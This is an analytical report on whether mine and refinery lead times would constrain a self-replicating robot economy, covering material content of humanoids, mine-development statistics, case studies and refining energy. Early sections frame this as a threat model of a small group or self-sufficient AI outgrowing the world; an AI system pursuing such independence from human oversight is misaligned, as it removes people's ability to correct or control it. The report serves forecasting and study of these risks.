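# Mining and Refining Lead Times as a Limit on Self-Replicating Robot Industry

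## Closed replication loops and the argument from mining

Self-replicating industry produces its own means of production without human workers. Robots run factories that make more robots, more factories and the machines inside them. A set of robots and factories that does this is called a replication loop. No single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describe machines spread over many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that only the whole array can reproduce. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), a proposal for industry on other planets, treats such a system as doubled once its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled, even if the new half looks different from the old one. The time this takes is the doubling time.

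A loop that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of roughly one year is possible with today's physical technology, once AI can direct robots as well as people direct their own bodies. They argue that a nation with a lead in AI and robotics could then quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else. The same worry applies to a small group, meaning a company, a faction or a handful of people without control of a major state's whole economy. One objection is that robots are made of refined metals, silicon and rare earths (a family of 17 metals, some of them essential to strong magnets), and that new mines and refineries take years or decades to open.

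### What one robot contains

Humanoid robots typically weigh 50 to 90 kilograms. Nikolic's *The next commodity battleground*, an analysis for the commodity research firm CRU, lists 17–25 kilograms of aluminium in each robot, 4–8 of copper, 4–8 of lithium, nickel and cobalt for the battery, and 1–2 of rare earths. Anand's *Humanoids' Insatiable Hunger for Minerals* (2025), drawing on Morgan Stanley research, gives 6.5 kilograms of copper, 2 of lithium, 1.5 of nickel, 3 of graphite, 0.2 of cobalt and about 1 of rare earths. Argus Media's *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025) gives an industry estimate of 3.5–4 kilograms of finished magnets. This fits both rare-earth figures, because the magnets are a neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) alloy that is about one-third rare earths by weight.

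Steel is harder to estimate because Nikolic includes it in the remainder, with plastics and other components. The remainder is large, and much of it is probably steel. Actuators, the units of motor, gears and bearings that move the joints, make up about 56% of a humanoid's weight, according to Industry Europe's *Trends and outlook for actuators*. For a 70-kilogram robot, the estimates combine roughly as follows.

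| Material | Kilograms | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 17–25 | Frame |
| Copper | 4–8 | Motor windings, wiring |
| Lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite | about 7 | Battery |
| NdFeB magnets | 3.5–4 | Motors |
| Steel, plastics, everything else | about 26–39 | Gears, bearings, housings, covers |
| Silicon | a few grams | Chips |

Copper is a good example of how a metal gets from the ground into a robot. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a study of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, puts the average ore grade at working copper mines at about 0.5%. Ore grade is the share of the wanted metal in the rock by weight, so the 6.5 kilograms of copper in one robot require at least 1.3 tonnes of ore, and somewhat more in practice because no process recovers all the metal. A mill crushes and grinds the ore, then separates the copper-bearing grains from the worthless ones. This produces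 about 22 kilograms of concentrate, a powder that is about 30% copper. A smelter melts the powder and removes most of the iron and sulphur, and a refinery takes out the remaining impurities. The copper is then pure enough for a wire mill to draw into wire and a motor factory to wind into coils. From here on, "refining" is used broadly to mean every step that turns ore or concentrate into material pure enough for manufacturing.

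### Factories, power and closure

Most of the metal in a replication loop is in equipment other than the robots. Engineers who design industry for the Moon have had to calculate these masses because every kilogram sent there must be launched. A NASA summer study in 1980 sketched a 100-tonne self-replicating lunar factory in which robots for paving, mining, assembly and repair weighed about 20 tonnes. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a 7.7-tonne starting set that includes three humanoid assemblers of 150 kilograms each, or 6% of the total. A metals refinery, chemical plants, 3D printers and power equipment make up most of the rest. The robots' share can be larger when manufacturing is faster, because many more of them are needed to assemble the parts. One such variant in the paper ends with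 up to 100,000 humanoids among 40,000 tonnes of equipment, which would be over a third of the mass at the same weight per robot.

The buildings and equipment around the robots are heavier on Earth, where they don't have to be launched by rocket. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a plant makes about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, close to the figure for car plants, which means about one square metre of floor for each robot made per year. A concrete slab 15 centimetres thick weighs about 360 kilograms per square metre, five times as much as the robot, and this leaves out the walls, the machine tools and all the plants that make components. In an ordinary industry, the floor lasts for decades, so its weight is spread over many robots. In a loop that doubles yearly, each year's production equals the number of robots in service at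 the start of the year, so there is about a square metre of floor for each of those robots.

Powering a robot takes more copper than the robot itself contains. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt, and according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a solar plant contains about 5.5 kilograms of copper per kilowatt. If panels deliver a fifth of their rated power on average over day and night, a robot working around the clock needs 5 kilowatts of panels and thus about 27 kilograms of copper, four times what is in its body. With the 0.3 kilowatts that Todd gives for Tesla's Optimus robot in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the figure falls to about 8 kilograms. Neither figure includes batteries for the night or the much larger demand of smelters and machine shops. Most of the loop's silicon also goes into the panels, as solar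 cells.

Metzger and colleagues use the word closure for a system's ability to reproduce every part of itself, so that its builders need to send nothing more. A closed loop is a replication loop that makes all its own inputs from raw ore, energy and air, and buys nothing. It must include mines and refineries to supply the steel in its presses and the copper in its power lines, as well as the materials for its robots. Metzger and colleagues point out that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, mainly because making computer chips requires heavy and expensive equipment. But if a loop doubles every year and buys a constant 1% of its mass, its purchases also double every year, and after ten years it is buying a thousand times as much as at the start. In the lunar design, even the tiny chips become too costly to launch within a few decades. Leaving mines and refineries out of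 the loop makes it much lighter and quicker to set up, but its dependence on outside mines and refineries then grows in the same way.

### Ore in the ground, yearly output and waiting time

People who doubt that metals could keep up with such growth may mean that there is too little ore in the ground, that the world produces too little metal per year, or that new production takes too long to start. People often treat these as one problem, though the remedies differ.

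Ore in the ground is the least serious of these limits, at least for the first several doublings. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper in all of history. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts identified deposits at some 2.1 billion tonnes, or 5 to 6 billion with undiscovered ones included. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy twice the present size would need roughly another 800 million tonnes, and the poorest ore worth mining would fall to about 0.37% copper. At five times the present size it would fall to 0.25%, and each tonne of metal would take twice as much mining equipment as now. At ten times, it would approach about 0.1%, the level below which copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and extraction becomes enormously more expensive. The world economy would reach that size in a little over three doublings, but a loop that starts small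 would need many more. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron and aluminium ores have no comparable barrier. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, judges that oil is the one resource that would run short.

Output is the amount of material that a mine, a refinery, or all the world's mines and refineries together deliver in a year. It can be too small for a given number of robots even when the deposits would last for centuries. A rich buyer can get around a shortage of output for a while by outbidding other users for the metal. Metal is not always the first thing to run short. Denain and Rivière, who mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, find that precision reducers, the gearboxes between a motor and a joint, would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year at today's capacity, before any raw material did.

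Even when ore and money are available, new output takes time. Lead time is the time from the start of a project to its first output, and for mines analysts usually count from the discovery of the deposit. A new plant then needs a further period, the ramp-up, to reach the production it was designed for. S&P Global (2026), reporting on metals for humanoid robots, finds that reserves are adequate for strong demand but present output is not. New sources would take years, with an average lead time of 17.9 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024. The argument from mining rests on the gap between such lead times and the time needed to build a robot factory, which Denain and Rivière estimate at six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

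### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A replication loop cannot grow without a growing supply of refined materials. "Turning ore into iron, aluminium and copper" and "Purifying silicon and separating rare earths" test this by looking at how industry makes the materials and what equipment and energy that takes.
2. New mines and refineries take many years to reach full output. "Why a new mine takes a decade or more" and "Why refineries take years to build and to reach full output" ask where the years go.
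3. Automation cannot shorten those years by much. "Which delays automation could shorten" goes through them one at a time.
4. Growth therefore stalls, or it depends on buying materials from existing producers. "How much a delay slows exponential growth" tests the stalling, and "How many robots existing metal supplies could build" shows how far purchases could go.
5. Sellers or governments can refuse those purchases. "Whether a small group could be cut off from refined materials" takes up this premise.

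If all five hold, a small group can use a replication loop to outgrow the rest of the world only if the rest of the world keeps supplying it. The conclusion is much weaker for a large state with its own mines and refineries, which would not depend on outside sellers for much of what it needs.

The step to the fourth premise is weaker than it looks. A ten-year lead time means that a mine begun today yields nothing for ten years, but it does not limit how many mines a builder can begin at once, and a builder who foresees the demand can start them early. Growth can also begin without new metal. Todd points out that car plants could switch to making robots, which weigh about 80 kilograms each compared with about 1,500 for a car, and that new factories would become necessary only after the existing industrial base was in use.

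### Forecasts of growth and self-sufficiency

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in two rough ways. The first divides the value added by US manufacturing in 2022 by the value of its physical capital. The result is about one half, which suggests doubling in two years, and they expect better management by AI to reduce this to a year or less. The second starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the construction of new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one. They give less weight to this second estimate, call the whole piece a rough research note, and end the appendix with a looser guess of "a few years". Both methods compare only dollar values, so they include the cost of copper through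 the price of goods but leave out the time needed to open another copper mine.

Binder also finds doubling about once a year, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in this calculation, so even a large rise in its cost does little to slow overall growth. This answers worries about expensive ore better than worries about lead times, because an input can be cheap and still arrive late. Binder allows for construction delays, but *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer study behind the essay, sets them at an average of one month for equipment and six months for structures.

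In the published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about something closer to a closed loop. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI integrated with mines, factories, chip plants and robots well enough to maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, with a median forecast of fifty years.

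Lee argues that present humanoids lack the touch and durability of a human body, and that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots would take another ten to twenty years. Lee also argues that people would be needed at too many scattered sites for one small crew to serve. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the job that the machines cannot, and the same holds for logging, telephone poles and crawl spaces under buildings. Cotra had suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee expects the number to be much higher, but does not commit to millions or hundreds of millions. Lee adds that only experienced workers have much of the knowledge industry depends on, so restarting the world's chip plants without their staff might take decades. Cotra replies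 that companies have strong incentives to train AI on those skills, and that a capable enough system could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

The remoteness of mines is a strong objection as long as robots can do only 99% of the work. It loses its force if general-purpose robots become as competent as Cotra expects, since a robot can be stationed in Chile as easily as a person. Lead times are a separate problem, because a fully competent robot crew can keep an existing mine running but still has to find a deposit, drill it, plan the pit and build the plant before it can open a second one.

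## Why a new mine takes a decade or more

Most of the time it takes to open a mine passes before construction begins. The International Energy Agency's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021) looks at the top 35 mining projects that began producing between 2010 and 2019. On average, they took 12.5 years to go from the discovery of the deposit to the end of the feasibility study, then 1.8 years to plan construction and 2.6 years to build. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) gives almost the same split for 127 mines in S&P Global's database.

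| Mines | Discovery to end of studies (years) | Decision to build | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 top projects, 2010–2019 (IEA) | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 16.9 |
| 127 mines, 2002–2023 (Bonakdarpour and colleagues) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Gold (70 of the 127) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |

### The stages of opening a mine

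A company looking for copper starts with geological maps, soil samples and aerial surveys that detect unusual magnetism or density in the rock. It then drills the most promising spots, most of which hold nothing worth mining. Lead times exclude this search because they start at discovery, which S&P Global's *New major copper discoveries remain scarce; late-stage assets drive growth* (2025) dates to the first drilling programme that found potentially profitable ore.

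A single hole samples a column of rock a few centimetres wide. To learn how much ore there is and how its grade varies, the company drills a grid of holes, sends samples to a laboratory and builds a three-dimensional model of the deposit. Miners call this drilling out the deposit. Manalo (2023), who compiles S&P Global's yearly lead-time studies, notes that recent copper projects have mostly been deep, low-grade deposits that take intensive exploration to define. Bonakdarpour and colleagues say proving a deposit can cost over a billion dollars. Small companies with no income from mining do much of the early drilling. They drill until their money runs out, then wait for investors to fund the next round.

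In the feasibility study, engineers work out whether the deposit would make money as a mine. They lay out the pit or tunnels, test how much metal they can recover from the ore, and estimate the cost of the mill, the power supply and the dam for the waste. Companies usually do this in three rounds of increasing detail, called the scoping, prefeasibility and feasibility studies. The result depends on the price of the metal, so a deposit rejected in one decade may be worth mining in a later one.

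Permitting overlaps with the studies, so it has no separate column in the table. On federal land in the United States, a company first submits a detailed plan of operations. Bonakdarpour and colleagues report that agencies often take years to accept this plan as complete. An environmental impact statement follows, which the government expects to take about four years, and several agencies can request revisions during that time. Manalo's 2023 study estimates that US permitting takes seven to ten years in all, compared with about two in Canada and Australia. The Canadian figure is probably too low for the whole process. The same study finds that Canadian mines take 26 months longer than the world average to get from discovery through feasibility, and Bonakdarpour and colleagues think that environmental studies and consultation can take as long in Canada as in the United States.

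American permits can also come quickly. Hermosa, a zinc and silver project in Arizona, received final federal approval in July 2026 after just over two years (Jamasmie, 2026, *South32 breaks decade-long US permit curse at Arizona project*). It was the first mining project to complete FAST-41, a programme that puts the federal agencies involved on a shared timetable.

Once the studies are done, the company has to raise money and obtain construction permits. This takes a year and a half to two years on average, but the time varies widely. Bystrinskoye, a copper mine in Russia, opened in 2018, seven years after its feasibility study was finished and 32 years after the deposit was discovered. Manalo (2024) attributes the delay to the trouble that Norilsk Nickel, Chinese investors and the Russian government, which backed the mine, had in securing funds.

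Construction includes the access road, power line, water supply, mill and waste dam as well as the mine itself. At an open pit, crews strip away the rock above the ore. At an underground mine, they sink shafts or drive tunnels down to it, which takes slightly longer. ("Which delays automation could shorten" covers how fast machines could do this work.) The lead time ends when production starts, so it excludes most of the ramp-up. The product is usually concentrate, which still needs refining.

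### Why the published averages differ

S&P Global's latest figures, in *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), put the average lead time for 232 deposits at 16 years. The 203 operating mines averaged 14 years. The other 29 deposits have completed feasibility studies but have not opened. They would average nearly 30 years if they open on the dates their owners give, or on the dates Manalo estimates where the owners give none.

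Averages in other editions range from 15.5 to 29 years, mostly because the editions include different mines. The figures of about 18 years that often appear in the press, and in S&P Global's own report on metals for humanoid robots, come from two of these editions and cover only mines that opened since 2020. The full sample in *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) averages 15.5 years.

| Study | Mines counted | Average lead time (years) |
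|---|---|---|
| Manalo, 2023 | 127 mines, found since 1980 and opened 2002–2023 | 15.7 |
| Manalo, 2024 | Mines opened 2020–2023 | 17.9 |
| Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2024 | 13 US mines, ten of them unopened | almost 29 |
| Manalo, 2025 | Worldwide sample | 15.5 |
| | Mines opened 2020–2024 | 17.8 |
| | United States | 19.1 |
| Manalo, 2026 | 232 deposits, found since 1990, 29 of them unopened | 16 |

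The American figure of 29 years needs the most care because it averages three mines that had opened with forecasts for ten that had not. The three were the only US mines in the database to have opened since 2002. They took 13 years on average, less than mines in Canada or Australia, and none was on federal land. Bonakdarpour and colleagues considered them unrepresentative, so they added ten projects that were still waiting and assumed a 2030 opening for any that had no date. For all thirteen to average almost 29 years, the ten unopened ones must average about 34. The National Mining Association, the US industry's lobby, supported the study and agreed its scope but supplied no data. The 2030 date was optimistic for some projects, so the figure isn't simply inflated.

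Manalo's 2026 study also compares the 30-year lead time for unopened mines with lead times in the 1990s, which were a fifth as long. Much of this difference comes from the sample, which includes only deposits found since 1990. Any mine in the sample that opened before 2000 therefore took ten years at most. The slower mines that opened in the 1990s were found in the 1970s and 1980s, so the sample leaves them out.

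Even so, some of the lengthening is probably real. In the 2024 edition, which covers deposits found as far back as the 1980s, the average rises from 12.7 years for mines opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those opened in 2020–2023. Whincup's *Early action can significantly reduce increasing lead times for critical mineral projects* reports a similar rise of 40% in 15 years, based on 226 projects reviewed by the consultancy ERM. Manalo points to longer exploration, permitting and studies, and to a longer wait between finishing the studies and starting construction.

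### Idle years and deposits already found

A mine's lead time includes years when no one is working on it. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, including 12 between the end of its feasibility studies and its first production, while the project changed owners and struggled to raise capital. Goro, a nickel mine in New Caledonia, took 28 years for similar reasons and because of local protests. Manalo adds that the slowest nickel mines date from a period of low nickel prices, when lenders had little reason to finance them. A provincial ban on open-pit mining accounts for 12 years of the wait at Tampakan, a copper and gold deposit found in the Philippines in 1992.

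The longest case on Bonakdarpour and colleagues' list of stalled US projects is a Nevada lithium deposit discovered in 1978. Lithium-ion batteries first went on sale in 1991, so for at least thirteen years there was hardly a market for a large lithium mine's output. Counting those years as development time makes sense for an investor who wants to know how long discoveries have taken to pay off, but the total is a poor measure of how long the work takes when someone badly wants the metal.

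The average also overstates the lead time for a builder who can choose between deposits. Lead times in the 2023 sample run from 6 to 32 years, and a builder in a hurry would pick sites like the fastest ones, with shallow, rich deposits close to a road and a power line, in a country whose government wants the mine. The number of such sites and the amount of metal they hold limit this strategy.

Known deposits are plentiful. S&P Global lists 258 copper deposits discovered between 1990 and 2024 that contain at least half a million tonnes of copper each, and 162 of them have yet to enter production. If those 162 are as large on average as the full list, they hold roughly 860 million tonnes, a little more than miners have ever extracted. The true figure is probably lower, because companies tend to develop the best deposits first.

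Only about a dozen of these 162 deposits are ready to build, with a finished feasibility study and no construction begun. Another 17 are already under construction, and the other 134 have no finished study. The 16 years don't include the search for a deposit, so taking over a known one saves only the time that previous owners have already spent on drilling and studies.

Some deposits are undeveloped because their ore is poor or they lie far from any port, and cheap robot labour could make those worth mining. Others are undeveloped because people nearby don't want a mine, and cheaper labour wouldn't remove that opposition.

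The published averages mostly describe mines opened at new sites, which is the slower way to get more metal. Manalo's 2023 study, for example, left out satellite mines, which lie close to an existing operation and send their ore to its mill. Expanding existing mines also adds output, and the IEA notes that expansions have shorter lead times. Copper companies have preferred this route since 2007.

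### Resolution and Loma Larga

Resolution, about 60 miles east of Phoenix, Arizona, is one of the largest undeveloped copper deposits in the world. Explorers found it in 1995, a kilometre beneath Oak Flat, a place that the San Carlos Apache and other tribes hold sacred. A joint venture of the mining companies Rio Tinto and BHP owns the deposit. President Eisenhower had closed the Oak Flat area to mining in 1955. In 2014, Congress passed a law ordering the government to trade 2,422 acres of the area to the joint venture for land elsewhere, according to Agri-Pulse.

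The Resolution Copper land exchange took more than eleven years. The U.S. Forest Service's *Resolution Copper Project and Land Exchange* dates the start of the environmental review to March 2016, the draft statement to August 2019 and the final statement to June 2025. Meanwhile, federal agencies rescinded and paused permits. In August 2025 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, issued a stay blocking the exchange. The U.S. Department of the Interior urged the court to lift it immediately in *Secretary Burgum Urges Action on Resolution Copper Project After Ninth Circuit Stay* (2025). The court ruled for the government on 13 March 2026. Eos reports that it acknowledged grave harm to Apache religious practice but held that Congress had decided the matter. Title to the land changed hands that day, and according to USDA (2026), the Forest Service issued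 its final decision three days later.

The company now owns the land but cannot yet build the mine. Arizona still has to issue permits for water, air and mine waste, and Manalo expects that further lawsuits could slow the project. The engineering is also unfinished, thirty-one years after the discovery. In November 2026 Rio Tinto approved $144 million for the feasibility studies and final design work that come before construction, on top of about $500 million announced in March (Smith, 2026, *Rio Tinto approves $144 million investment to advance Resolution Copper project*).

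Rio Tinto's head of copper, Katie Jackson, has said that production could slip to the mid-2030s, which would make the lead time about 40 years. The mine's depth accounts for part of that. Langford, writing in the trade press, estimates that deep underground mines of this size need nearly a decade of construction and ramp-up after the owners decide to build. About three-quarters of the 40 years would therefore have been spent on other things.

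Even an approved project can fail altogether. In June 2025, Ecuador granted an environmental licence for Loma Larga, a gold deposit in Azuay province owned by the Canadian company DPM Metals. It revoked the licence in October after protests by Indigenous groups, farmers and local authorities. *Ecuador revokes environmental license for DPM to develop gold project* reports opponents' arguments that the mine would affect the Quimsacocha water reserve and endanger people's health. Creamer Media's *DPM mulls options after Loma Larga enviro licence is revoked* (2025) reports DPM's objection that the licence had followed a rigorous government process. The dispute may go to international arbitration, where the company could win compensation but probably not permission to build the mine.

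Manalo dropped Loma Larga from the 2026 sample because the project no longer has any path to construction. This is reasonable for a study of lead times, but the averages then include only delays that have ended or are expected to end. They understate the risk that a mine never opens, which matters most to a builder who needs one particular deposit. For a builder who can start at twenty sites and lose a few, that risk is mainly an extra cost.

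### Mines that opened fast

Arcadia, a lithium mine 40 kilometres outside Harare in Zimbabwe, went from first drilling to trial production in under seven years. In its *Results of Scoping Study* (2016), the mine's original owner, the small Australian company Prospect Resources, expected production by the middle of 2017, a year after drilling began. The deposit was well suited to a quick start, with high-grade ore near the surface.

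| Step at Arcadia | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling begins | July 2016 | |
| Full feasibility study | November 2018 | 2 years 4 months |
| Zhejiang Huayou Cobalt completes its purchase | April 2022 | 3 years 5 months |
| Trial production | March 2023 | 11 months |

More than half the time passed between the feasibility study and the sale. Huayou, a large Chinese producer of battery materials, then bought the project for $422 million and spent another $300 million on a processing plant, which it finished in nine months, according to Reuters (2023). The plant can process 4.5 million tonnes of ore a year. SMM's *Introduction of Arcadia Lithium Project in Africa* describes an earlier plan that allowed two years to build a plant about half that size. Exports began in April 2023. The deposit was the same as in 2018, but the new owner had money and a use for the lithium.

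Kakula, a copper mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo, was quicker still by one count. Kamoa Copper, which runs the mine, dates the discovery to 2016 and produced the first concentrate on 25 May 2021, a little over five years later. But Kakula is part of a larger complex whose first deposit, Kamoa, was discovered in 2009, and counting from then gives twelve years. Ivanhoe Mines (2021), the Canadian company that found both deposits, cites 24 years of exploration and development. All three numbers are correct, but the five years are the best guide to how quickly a company can open a mine in a district it already knows, with people and equipment there. The 24 years include the search, which S&P Global's method would leave out.

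The fastest of the three is Jianxiawo in the Chinese province of Jiangxi. A subsidiary of CATL, the world's biggest maker of electric-car batteries, won the right to explore the site at an auction on 20 April 2022 (Monika 2022, *CATL's subsidiary secures exploration right at mine lot in Yichun*). By August 2025 the mine was in production, and analysts expected it to supply about 3% of the world's lithium. Going from auction to production therefore took at most three years and four months. This excludes the time it took to discover the deposit, since the auction lot came with an estimate of the ore it held.

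Mining at Jianxiawo, CATL's lithium mine in China, had run ahead of its permits. Production stopped on 9 August 2025, when a permit expired and CATL failed to extend it. The government had valued the mining right in 2022 as a deposit of kaolinite, a clay used in ceramics, and *CATL sees progress in bid to restart key China lithium mine* describes a new levy that the company had to pay before it could get a mining licence. The mine restarted briefly in July 2026 but closed again after losing its environmental approval. Benchmark's *CATL's Jianxiawo lithium mine has EIA revoked* reports that the new review could last into 2027 and that Benchmark has cut its forecast of the mine's 2026 output by almost half. So even in a country that wants the mine, a builder can get ahead of the permits for a while, but the authorities can still shut the mine down later. A small group would be more exposed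 to this risk than a state, which issues its own permits.

Chinese companies owned all or part of each of the three fast mines, and none of the mines was in a country with a slow permitting system like that of the United States. The mines were also hand-picked, so although they show what has been possible at good sites with willing governments and ample money, they don't indicate how many such sites exist.

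### The share that is physical work

Construction takes 2.6 years of the IEA's 16.9-year average lead time, or 15%. The share is also 15% for Bonakdarpour and colleagues' 127 mines and for the copper mines among them, but 22% for nickel. At Arcadia, construction took nine months, or 11% of the time from first drilling to trial production. About 85% of an average lead time therefore goes to exploring the deposit after its discovery, carrying out studies, obtaining consent and raising money.

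Exploring a deposit also involves physical work, namely drilling and laboratory testing. None of these averages separates drilling from the desk studies, permit applications and idle years around it. At Arcadia, drilling and studies together took 28 months. If a larger and deeper deposit needs three to five years of drilling and testing, a rough estimate for all physical work is five and a half to seven and a half years out of sixteen, or 35–45%. A deposit like Resolution would need more.

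The rest of the time is spent waiting, and money shortens only some of it. A rich builder can skip the search for investors and buy a deposit that others have already drilled, as Huayou did, but cannot buy a court ruling or the consent of local residents. Once the drilling, permits and funding are in place, construction takes about two and a half years at an average site.

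## Turning ore into iron, aluminium and copper

A new mine delivers ore or concentrate, which a robot factory cannot use directly. Iron and aluminium ores are compounds of the metal with oxygen, and most copper ore is a compound with sulphur. Plants must remove the oxygen or sulphur, along with the surrounding rock, to get metal. Refining takes a lot of energy and heavy equipment, but most of the material passes through the plants in hours or days.

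### The minimum energy

Iron gives off energy when it rusts, because it is combining with oxygen. Turning the rust back into iron takes at least as much energy as the rusting could have supplied, whatever the method. Every material has a minimum of this kind, its Gibbs floor: the least energy with which any process could turn substances found in nature into the finished material. It follows from an equation of the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs:

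ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

ΔH is the total energy the reaction absorbs. TΔS, the temperature multiplied by the change in entropy (a measure of disorder), is the part that can come from the surroundings as heat. The remainder, ΔG, is the minimum that electricity or another chemical reaction must supply. It depends only on the starting and finishing substances, so no future technology can reduce it.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Requirements for Aluminum Production* (2007) calculates the minimum energy needed to make aluminium from its oxide. Splitting the oxide into aluminium and oxygen has a Gibbs free energy change (ΔG) of 8.16 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram of metal. Another 0.48 kWh of heat keeps the reaction from cooling, and 0.39 kWh leaves the metal molten at 960 °C, for a total of 9.03 kWh per kilogram. The minimum for iron is far lower because iron binds oxygen much less tightly.

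| Metal | Gibbs floor (kWh per kg) | Efficient plants (kWh per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron, from iron oxide | 1.8 | about 3.6 |
| Aluminium, from aluminium oxide | 8.2 | about 17 |
| Copper, from copper-iron sulphide | below zero | about 10 |

The 17 kWh for aluminium is made up of 13 kWh of electricity and about 4 kWh of chemical energy in the carbon that the process burns. Copper's floor is below zero because oxidising the sulphur in the ore releases more energy than freeing the copper takes. In practice, most of the energy used to produce copper goes into other steps, especially moving and grinding rock.

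Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors* defines best practice as the most efficient process in commercial use anywhere in the world. For iron and aluminium, best practice uses at most about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed this. A perfect process could make at most about twice as much metal from the same energy. For a self-replicating industry that doubles every year, that gain would equal one year's growth in its energy supply.

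Published averages for steel look worse than this. The *Sustainability Indicators Report 2025* (2025) from worldsteel, the industry association, gives 23.88 gigajoules per tonne for blast-furnace steel in 2024, or 6.6 kWh per kilogram, which is more than three times the floor. But the report seems to count more than the energy used in the furnaces. It gives 9.84 gigajoules per tonne for steel melted from scrap, while the U.S. Department of Energy's *Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (2013) finds that melting takes only 2.1–2.4. The difference presumably includes rolling and power-station fuel, both of which the Department leaves out. The Use Less Group's *Steel Efficiency Analysis* puts average steelmaking worldwide only a little over 10% behind current best practice, so ordinary plants would gain little by copying the best ones.

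### Iron and steel

Blast furnaces supply the iron for 72% of the world's steel, according to IRENA's *Iron and steel*, an overview by the International Renewable Energy Agency. The process starts in coke ovens, which bake coal without air for most of a day and leave a porous, nearly pure form of carbon called coke. Conveyors drop layers of ore, coke and limestone into the top of the furnace, a tall steel tower with a brick lining. Air at about 1,200 °C blows in near the bottom and burns the coke to carbon monoxide. As this gas rises, it takes the oxygen from the ore:

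Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

The lowest part of the furnace is hotter than 1,500 °C. Molten iron collects there, under a layer of slag that forms from the limestone and the remains of the rock. The iron still contains 4–5% carbon, which makes it brittle. A second vessel, the converter, blows pure oxygen through the iron for about twenty minutes, which burns off most of the carbon and produces steel.

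A tonne of steel made this way takes roughly 1.4 tonnes of ore, 0.8 tonnes of coal and 0.3 tonnes of limestone. Coal supplies 70–80% of the energy, according to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*. Mining, preparing and transporting the raw materials accounts for only about 10% of it. A closed loop with blast furnaces would therefore need a coal mine, coke ovens, a limestone quarry and an oxygen plant as well as an iron mine.

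Direct reduction avoids the coke. Hydrogen, or a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide made from natural gas, flows through the ore at 800–1,000 °C:

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

Direct reduction is too cool to melt iron, so the product is a solid, spongy lump. An electric arc furnace then melts it at about 1,600 °C. With natural gas, the whole route uses 23.30 gigajoules per tonne, according to worldsteel, almost the same as the blast furnace route. Its advantage is that gas and electricity replace most of the coal.

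If the hydrogen is made from water, electricity can supply nearly all the energy for ironmaking. The reaction takes 54 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of iron. Making that hydrogen takes 2.7 megawatt-hours (MWh), at about 50 kWh per kilogram, and melting the iron adds about 0.6 MWh. These figures exclude any energy to heat the gas. Few steelmakers use this method yet, because coal and natural gas are usually cheaper. But a closed loop on solar power could use it to make steel mainly from ore, water and electricity, without opening coal mines.

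Steel then has to be rolled into sheets, beams and bars, the step with the largest theoretical energy savings. Hot rolling takes 2.0–2.4 gigajoules per tonne, and the U.S. Department of Energy puts the theoretical minimum at 0.03. Most of the energy goes into reheating metal that was molten a little earlier, so casting it closer to its final shape saves some of it. But rolling accounts for only about a tenth of the energy in new steel, and the Department's practical minimum is 0.9 gigajoules per tonne.

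### Aluminium

Industry purifies aluminium oxide by the Bayer process, then splits it with electricity in Hall-Héroult cells. It uses electricity because carbon monoxide cannot remove the oxygen from aluminium oxide at any temperature a blast furnace could use. Both methods date from the 1880s. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, making a tonne of aluminium takes 5.1 tonnes of bauxite, the usual ore, which yields 1.93 tonnes of pure oxide, called alumina.

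The Bayer process has four steps.

1. Hot caustic soda dissolves the aluminium compounds in crushed bauxite, under pressure and at 180–250 °C.
2. The liquid settles and leaves behind iron oxide, sand and other impurities. This waste, red mud, amounts to between 0.3 and 2.5 kilograms per kilogram of alumina.
3. The clear liquid cools, and seed crystals make the aluminium come out of solution as a hydrate, a compound that contains water.
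4. A kiln at 980–1,300 °C drives off the water and leaves alumina, a dry white powder.

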